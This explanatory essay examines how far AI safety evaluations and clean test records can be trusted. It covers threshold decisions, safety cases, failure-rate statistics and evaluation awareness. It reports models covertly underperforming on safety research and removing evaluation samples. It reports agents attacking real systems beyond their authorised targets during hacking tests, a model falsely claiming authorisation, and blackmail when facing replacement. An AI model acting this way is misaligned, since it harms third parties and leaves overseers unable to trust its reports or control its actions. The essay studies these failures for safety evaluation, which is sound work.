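In May 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a two-day planning trial, people using Opus 4 scored 63%, which was 2.53 times the score of the internet-only group and below the threshold of 2.8. But Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and the threshold was equivalent to a score of 70% (2.8 × the internet-only group's 25%), so the true score could have been above the threshold. The top of Sonnet 4's range was 53%, which was below the threshold.

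Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but made critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding. Some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that includes the classifiers and tighter security for the model's parameters. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 needed these protections, but applied them partly to get practice before a model clearly required them.

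Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Only a finding that the model lacked the relevant capabilities would meet that condition. Better classifiers or a long period without an attack would not.

Nine months later, the company still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 posed. It didn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much practical laboratory skill mattered, and the company could test the model only on safer stand-ins for the real tasks. Repeating the trial with more people would narrow the margin of error but would not resolve these uncertainties.

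By February 2026, Anthropic had made the precaution a standard by requiring ASL-3 protections for any model whose general abilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4 in automated tests. It reserved the expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections. A new model at Opus 4's level would therefore get the stricter safeguards, although nobody had established that Opus 4 needed them, and would not undergo the trial most likely to show that lighter ones were enough.

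Anthropic does not appear to have ended a precaution of this kind. It has given some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, only the baseline protections, but it did so from the start rather than removing stricter protections after release. Loosening Fable 5's biology filter doesn't count either, because Anthropic had already judged that model capable of significant harm. Commercial incentives may partly explain this. If newer models need the safeguards anyway, the company has little reason to pay for research that might let it remove them from an old one. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, records that this later model probably did cross the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI or Google may have acted differently.

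On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

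METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Opus 4.6 and earlier models had done so well on most of the autonomy tests that the tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day may know more about its weaknesses than any benchmark shows, but these employees were judging their own company's product.

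Anthropic took precautions with both Opus 4.6, which formally received a safe result, and Opus 4, which did not. It added classifiers and new security controls for Opus 4. For Opus 4.6, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on the threshold finding alone, keeping a promise it had made when it launched Opus 4.5. Someone who wanted to lift a restriction because of the Opus 4.6 finding would have to explain why they trusted it more than Anthropic did.

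### Results from before and after mitigation

A model may give no dangerous answers because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards make it refuse, and that result alone doesn't show which. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, therefore argue that developers should report evaluations from both before and after mitigation. The first should measure the ability of a version of the model that never refuses, and the second should measure how often the model complies with dangerous requests once mitigations are in place.

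Their four possible combinations lead to different kinds of release:

| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the dangerous ability | Hosted service or open weights | Possibly safe to release, but later models need stronger mitigations |
| Has the dangerous ability | Hosted service with restrictions, and no release of the parameters | No release until the mitigations improve |

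In early 2025, most companies published evaluation results from either before or after mitigation, but not both. OpenAI had given detailed figures for both stages for its o1 model. Google described only how Gemini 1.5 behaved after mitigation. At the time, Google's cloud service let customers retrain the model on any data they liked, and so remove its refusals.

To show how the two measurements work together, the researchers tested four models on chemistry. They had no access to versions without mitigations, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions. These questions touch on dangerous knowledge but seem harmless enough that the models almost never refuse them. Then they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. A separate automated grader scored the answers.

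GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. Judged on ability alone, GPT-4o and o1 would have been in the same category. If 60% accuracy is too high to be safe, o1 might still be suitable for a hosted service, whereas GPT-4o would need stronger mitigations before any release.

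The example is more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring the models. Complying with half of the 39 requests means giving only about 20 answers, and answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes its cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance as arbitrary. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, all four models might be fit for release, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a reason for concern about its successors.

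When a safe result depends on refusals, the developer should also report the result from before mitigation, because only that result shows how much harm could follow if the refusals stopped working. The case for reporting both is weaker when the developer has shown that the model can't help build a weapon. One convincing reason why the system is safe is then arguably enough to decide whether to lift its restrictions, and its refusal rate hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues argue that the refusal rate still helps the developer prepare for more capable models.

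### Safety cases and when they expire

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim might be that a model can't carry out a certain attack, and the evidence might be its failure on 50 test tasks. The argument has to give a reason why a model that fails those tasks would also fail to carry out the attack in reality.

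AI developers borrowed the practice of making safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build to a specification and a case usually remains valid until the design changes. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when that model has changed.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Because DeepMind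 claimed only that the model was unable to cause this harm, it didn't have to prove that the model had good intentions, which would have been harder.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the premises are true and exactly what the conclusion covers. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do, but found large gaps.

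The case also left some terms undefined. DeepMind did not say how much damage counted as severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind also did not say whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal" use meant use within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without those details, nobody can tell which restriction the case would justify lifting.

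The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, not scheming, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it gets through ordinary checks. In the diagram of its argument, DeepMind claimed broadly that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. The CrowdStrike failure is stronger evidence against that claim than against a narrower one about scheming.

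The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The reviewers also wanted evidence about the organisation, including how its oversight worked in practice. Anthropic's classifier gap shows why such evidence matters, since no test of Claude itself could have revealed a wrong setting on the contractor platforms.

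They judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it as research. Their criticisms are therefore better reasons not to base a release on the paper's case than to dismiss the research.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie that limit to any measurable condition. Its engineers would probably improve some of the abilities whose weakness supported that conclusion during those months. Better planning makes a model more useful but may also make it stealthier, and an agent that understands its circumstances can do more work unaided.

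Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case specify the model version, setting and level of ability it covers. It should also list what would trigger re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, wider use or new information about threats, and describe how the developer will collect reports of strange behaviour and near misses. The case for Gemini could then have lapsed before the four months were over, for example if the model reached a stated score on a stealth test or gained access to another internal system.

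## How far a clean test record can be trusted

A safety case can specify the right system and setting but still rely on too few tests. Developers often support their safety case with a clean test record, meaning that the failure they feared never occurred in testing. The value of that record depends partly on how many tests were run and partly on whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

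### What a run of clean tests rules out

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 100 uses will pass 50 tests in a row about 60% of the time, so 50 clean tests are poor evidence that a system fails less often than that.

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

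(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation therefore reduces to np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

When n tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 sets of n tests would come out clean. The true rate may also be far below the bound, or zero, and the tests can't show which.

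After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that means up to 1,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The number of tests needed depends on how serious the harm is and how much use will grow when the restriction is lifted. A thousand badly formatted spreadsheets a day may be tolerable, but a single usable recipe for a weapon is not. If a developer opens a system from 50 organisations to everyone, use may rise a thousandfold, and the same test record would then be consistent with a thousand times as many failures.

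Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road traffic in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

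Testing is easier for AI developers in one respect, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. This makes it feasible to test a model on three million short questions, but three million long tasks would be much harder. The hacking exercises that went wrong for Anthropic in 2026, for example, each took between about 10 and 34 hours.

### Conditions the rule depends on

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the kind of use the tests sample. If testers give a programming assistant 3,000 short exercises, a clean record gives no upper bound on how often it fails during a week-long project. A mixed test set has the same problem if it contains hardly any of the situations in which the system is likely to fail.

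The tests must also be independent. Suppose testers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, making 3,000 tests. If all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, they count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. Counts of failures have the same problem. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), most of the 19 belonged to a few linked chains of behaviour, driven mainly by one agent. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The outlet called this split "a count, not a rate" because AISI hadn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

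A clean record on randomly chosen prompts doesn't show that a system is safe against attackers. Suppose only one prompt in 100,000 gets a harmful answer. Random testing would rarely find such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly and share it with others. The average failure rate over all possible prompts then no longer reflects the danger. This is why developers pay people to attack their safeguards rather than rely on random samples of traffic.

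Testers also have to fix the number of tests in advance and count all of them. A system that fails an average of three times in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If its developer finds a reason to discard each failed batch and try again, the chance of a clean batch within ten attempts rises to 40%. The report on that batch would look the same as the report on a safer system that passed the first time.

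Finally, the upper bound on the failure rate holds only if graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 runs with possible internet access and found three break-ins involving six runs, four of which had attacked the same company. Someone who had read 3,000 of these runs, chosen at random, would have had about an 88% chance of finding none of the six.

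Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its full review had overlooked a set of transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that set, from a January run that had counted as an ordinary test for about seven months. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

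### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close the model came to giving one on each question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. A question's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

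If a question draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average, a tester who asks it once will almost certainly get a safe answer. If users send 10,000 questions like it, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A model can therefore be unsafe at scale even if no single question reliably produces a harmful answer.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few most dangerous questions, so the researchers forecast how dangerous the worst question will be as the number of questions grows. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for predicting things like record floods, suggests that these scores will often follow a straight line:

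ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. To forecast the worst score among n questions, they find the ψ at which S(ψ) equals 1/n.

If the probability that a question elicits a harmful answer is written as 10^−k, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the k of the most dangerous question by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the most dangerous 1% each have a probability of at least one in a million (k = 6), and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least one in 10,000 (k = 4). The factor is then two thirds. The most dangerous of 10,000 questions should have a k of about 2.7, or a probability of about 1 in 460. Among 100,000 questions, it should have a k of about 1.8, or 1 in 60. The tester would probably have seen no harmful answers, yet after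 release somebody is likely to send a question that elicits one about once in every 60 tries.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then compared forecasts from small samples with the results in much larger ones. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they did so in 72% of cases. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions instead of only the most dangerous ones. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a release look safer than it is.

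Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. The forecasts predicted when some question would draw that content more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases. The researchers also tested the method on misaligned behaviour, using 100,000 instructions for an AI assistant and multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when it has a real task and real tools.

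The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, far short of the billions a popular system receives. They assume that questions after release resemble those in the test and that nobody adapts their questions to the model's answers. They are also based on just ten data points, so a different sample can noticeably change the fitted line. A tenfold error is small for this kind of forecast, but it matters for a release decision because a system forecast to fail once a day might fail ten times.

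A developer could still learn a good deal by applying the method to requests from an early group of users before admitting more. The forecast would be sound if later users asked the same sorts of questions, but developers often restrict access because they expect some of the people they exclude to ask different ones.

### When a model recognises a test

This arithmetic assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could undermine that assumption. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both recognised tests more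 easily in transcripts of a model acting as an agent with tools than in transcripts of a model chatting.

Recognising a test makes the results less reliable only if the model then behaves differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, built situations in which a model could gain something by withholding or distorting information that mattered to its task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all sometimes did so. In a further experiment, the researchers varied whether a model's reasoning treated the situation as a test, and found that the model withheld or distorted information less often when it did. OpenAI also trained o3 not to do this, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model recognised tests more often, so its behaviour in real use may have improved less.

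Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Only 300 of its 3,000 clean tests are then informative, so the rule of three's upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the record contains no information about its behaviour in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

Newer models seem to be more aware that they may be undergoing a test. GPT-6 Astra mentioned this possibility in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so the true rate may be even higher. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that the model's awareness made Apollo's tests much less useful. In November, OpenAI reported even more signs of evaluation awareness in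 GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that it is safe to assume future versions will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. Two releases are limited evidence for that prediction, but they give developers no reason to plan on the opposite.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. It observes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

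### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The tests took place in a simulated workplace, and models shown transcripts from it alongside transcripts of real use couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, and that result deserves more weight than a clean record from an obviously artificial test.

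A realistic test can still cover too few situations. In follow-up work, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A model that never starts sabotage may still continue it, which matters if one AI agent takes over unfinished work from another. AISI urged caution about these figures because the models were increasingly aware of being tested and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

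Developers can also build tests from real traffic. OpenAI's researchers described one way in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). They took past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply and had a new model write its own. Because a real person wrote the request for a real purpose, it contains few of the clues that would let a model recognize an invented test. Using this method, the researchers found a fault that test writers would have been unlikely to anticipate: GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented the answer as if it had come from a search.

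OpenAI ran a simulation of Astra involving more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra triggered roughly half as many of the more serious warnings of misalignment as Sol did. The sample is large and realistic, so this is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on tasks of that kind. It is weaker evidence about how Astra behaves with the public, who give it different tasks and may describe them less clearly than OpenAI's engineers.

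Past traffic is less useful for deciding whether to lift a restriction because it comes from people who had access under the old rules and knew what the old model could do. If a filter had been blocking requests to write exploits, legitimate users would have stopped sending them, and the traffic would contain few of the requests the developer is about to allow. Long tasks are also difficult to replay, because once the new model takes a different step from the old one, someone has to simulate how the files, websites and people would have responded. The simulation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

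### When a low score hides ability

A clean result on a test of dangerous abilities is a low score, so a model that does less than it can will look safer than it is, whatever its reason. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra sometimes underperformed during ordinary work. Staff had seen it add needless preliminary steps, abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that didn't exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an account by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a project on AI sabotage that made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

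To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. The names, comments and documentation presented the work as safety research in one version and as research on improving AI abilities in the other. OpenAI graded the results against a hidden list of items. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. Sol showed essentially no gap.

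Open refusals explained only part of the difference. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded them, and 4.7 points after it then excluded cases in which Astra's reasoning included a stated intention to hold back secretly. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every case in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. So doubt was a fairly good marker of the problem, although Astra seldom wrote down a decision to do less.

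OpenAI's figures from internal use probably understate how often Astra helps less without telling the user. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to do this in 0.25% of tasks about safety and alignment, compared with 0.11% of tasks in ordinary research on AI abilities. These figures count only explicit decisions, and most of the gap in the paired test remained after OpenAI removed such cases.

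OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to influence decisions about its release. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the researcher Marcus Williams's simpler explanation that the model finds safety research tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Astra's underperformance grew by half when OpenAI told it to be careful, which fits that explanation. The underperformance also grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, though OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

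For someone judging a clean record, a model's motive for underperforming matters less than the effect on its score. If OpenAI had run only the safety version, it would have seen a score of 10% on a hard task and had no reason to suspect that the model could do better. A reluctant model could score similarly low on a test of weapons knowledge. Testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses may not prevent this, since Astra's gap barely narrowed when OpenAI excluded the open refusals. Presenting the same task in a harmless setting is a useful further check. If the score rises, the developer should not treat the lower one as evidence of inability.

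The finding also affects tests that AI systems help to carry out. In some cases, Astra removed samples from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. If a developer uses such a model to write, run or grade its tests, the record could be clean because the model did only part of the work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so an absence of warnings wouldn't show that the tests were complete.

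### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

The hacking tests that went wrong in 2026 had real victims. Anthropic's four incidents, across seven runs, all happened in exercises from the same outside supplier. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and repeatedly tried to abandon the task. Another error prevented it from doing so, and it went on to enter someone else's machine.

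Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that any model would go this far. Anthropic had audited Mythos 5, but never in a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When it later built a simulated exercise of that kind and ran it 150 times, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

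These percentages come from an automated tester that was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions, so the percentages don't predict how often Claude will do harm in use. A model with a serious fault can still have a long clean record. If one task in 100,000 created those conditions, a model that then did harm 82% of the time would have a 98% chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without incident.

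A clean result in one situation may not carry over to a similar one. In a simplified simulation of the break-in at Hugging Face, none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack. In a test of whether models would try to leave their sandbox, the closed environment they work in, Mythos 5.1 never tried, although it had acted harmfully in a third of the hacking exercises. Anthropic also replayed the real incidents up to a critical moment and let other models take the next step. Opus 5 always held back when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never did when it took over from an internal research model.

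That internal model's behavior had seemed somewhat reassuring. After breaking into an outside account, it identified its surroundings as real and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays. The good outcome in the original run was probably luck, which a single transcript could not have shown.

Anthropic's tests also failed to identify the safer of two candidates. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it easier to work with. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's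 behaviour. Two models with nearly identical test results may still differ greatly in situations the tests leave out.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave either better or worse than it would in use, so a developer can't correct for this by applying a standard discount to the test results. In the experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. But in every severely harmful run of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 had reasoned in much the same way on the real internet, so a model can reach that conclusion wrongly and cause real harm.

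AISI's incident involved a different exercise, in which the testers had deliberately provided internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28. The team then discovered that agents had been acting against real people and organisations. The exercise measured how far a model could get into a simulated network, so the testers could not have learned from a good score that the model was also attacking a stranger's software project.

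In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it describes as an examination of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 could agree that an attack would be harmful and then proceed with it.

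A test that only asks a model what it ought to do would therefore have given a misleadingly good result. Sensible answers are evidence that the model can recognise harm, but not that it tends to avoid it. Opus 4.7 had a similar weakness. When asked whether it was authorised to attack the real company, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

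The problem was more severe in some models than in others. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic, in a separate analysis, replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Models also respond to different warnings. Evidence that the target was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the target in 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of those with the evidence. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firmer instruction from the user cut it to zero.

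Two tests of Astra show how much a clean record can depend on the details of the test. In OpenAI's test, which was modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol often went beyond its authorised target and Astra never did. In AISI's simulated test, Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra could not reach the real systems in AISI's test, but it often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went past them.

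OpenAI concluded from its alignment evaluations as a whole that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Even if that is true on average, AISI's result would still be a reason to keep requiring a person to approve Astra's actions in security work. The attacks became much rarer when AISI told the model that anything not specifically listed was out of bounds. If the remaining failures were tolerable, a developer could drop the approval requirement for tasks whose instructions list every permitted target and keep it for the rest.

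## When a mitigation counts as a repair

The instruction that made Astra attack outside software less often did not change the model, so a user who leaves it out will presumably get the old behaviour back. Many mitigations raise the same problem. The system now passes a test it used to fail, and someone has to work out what the pass depends on.

Developers deal with faults in four broad ways. They can remove the hazard, so that the model no longer has the dangerous knowledge or tendency. They can suppress it by training the model not to do something it still could do. They can block it from outside, for example with a classifier, and leave the model unchanged. Or they can patch one known instance, such as a reported jailbreak, by training the model or adjusting a filter. A patch covers only that instance and perhaps some similar ones.

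### Tests that tell them apart

The system will probably pass the original test after any of these changes, so rerunning that test can't show which kind of change the developer has made, but other tests can.

| Mitigation | What the tester does | What the tester should see |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Switches off the outside safeguards, then tries to restore the ability with skilled prompts and retraining | The ability returns no faster than in a model that never had it |
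| Suppression | Does the same | The model behaves safely at first, but a jailbreak or a little retraining brings the ability back |
| Blocking | Switches off the outside safeguards | The harmful answers return at once |
| Patching | Changes the wording, target or task of the known case | The fault returns in some of the variations |

Testing whether a skill has been removed requires a comparison with a model that never had it, because retraining can teach new skills as well as recover old ones. If a treated model regains a skill after 50 examples and a similar model that never had it needs 5,000, the treated model probably still had most of the knowledge. It is harder to establish that a harmful tendency has been removed, because retraining can make almost any model misbehave. The model's behavior in unfamiliar situations, without retraining, is more useful evidence.

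In 2026, Anthropic published a summary of a method that comes close to removal. The method isolates dual-use knowledge in particular modules of a language model, which the developer can switch on or off. If the isolation is complete, a jailbreak can't recover the knowledge while those modules are off. But a developer who published all the model's parameters would publish the modules too. To remove the knowledge, the developer would have to delete the modules and then check that none of it remained in the rest of the network.

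Tests of a block should last long enough to include persistent attackers, because a filter can stop every first attempt and still fail against someone who keeps trying. The testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

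With a patch, the main unknown is how many similar faults remain. Two teams that search separately can provide a rough estimate. If each finds 20 jailbreaks and 10 of them are the same, the second team has rediscovered half of the first team's list, so each team has probably found about half of the total, or about 40. Together they have found 30, so about 10 remain. If the lists share only one jailbreak, the estimated total rises to 400 (20 × 20 ÷ 1). The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams tend to find the easy ones first.

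Removing dangerous knowledge can support an inability claim, while suppression and blocking support only a claim about safeguards. A patch supports much less, but it may be enough to lift a restriction imposed only because of the patched fault, if the rest of the case for release was sound.

### Why the original test loses its value

A test covers a small sample of the situations in which a fault might appear. Its result is evidence about the other situations only if the developer hasn't treated the sample differently from them. A model trained on the test can learn how to behave in those scenarios and remain unchanged everywhere else.

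Anthropic ran into this problem after experiments in 2025 in which models from several developers faced fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email was about to be replaced and had evidence that the executive responsible was having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, a paper from Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic then looked for training that would prevent such behaviour.

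*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. It measured misbehaviour with three honeypots (test situations that tempt a model to do something harmful), which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

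The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the test, collected responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the model resisted. Training on these examples only cut the rate from 22% to 15%, even though each one showed a model resisting nearly the same temptation as in the test. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and deleted the instructions before training. This brought the rate down to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

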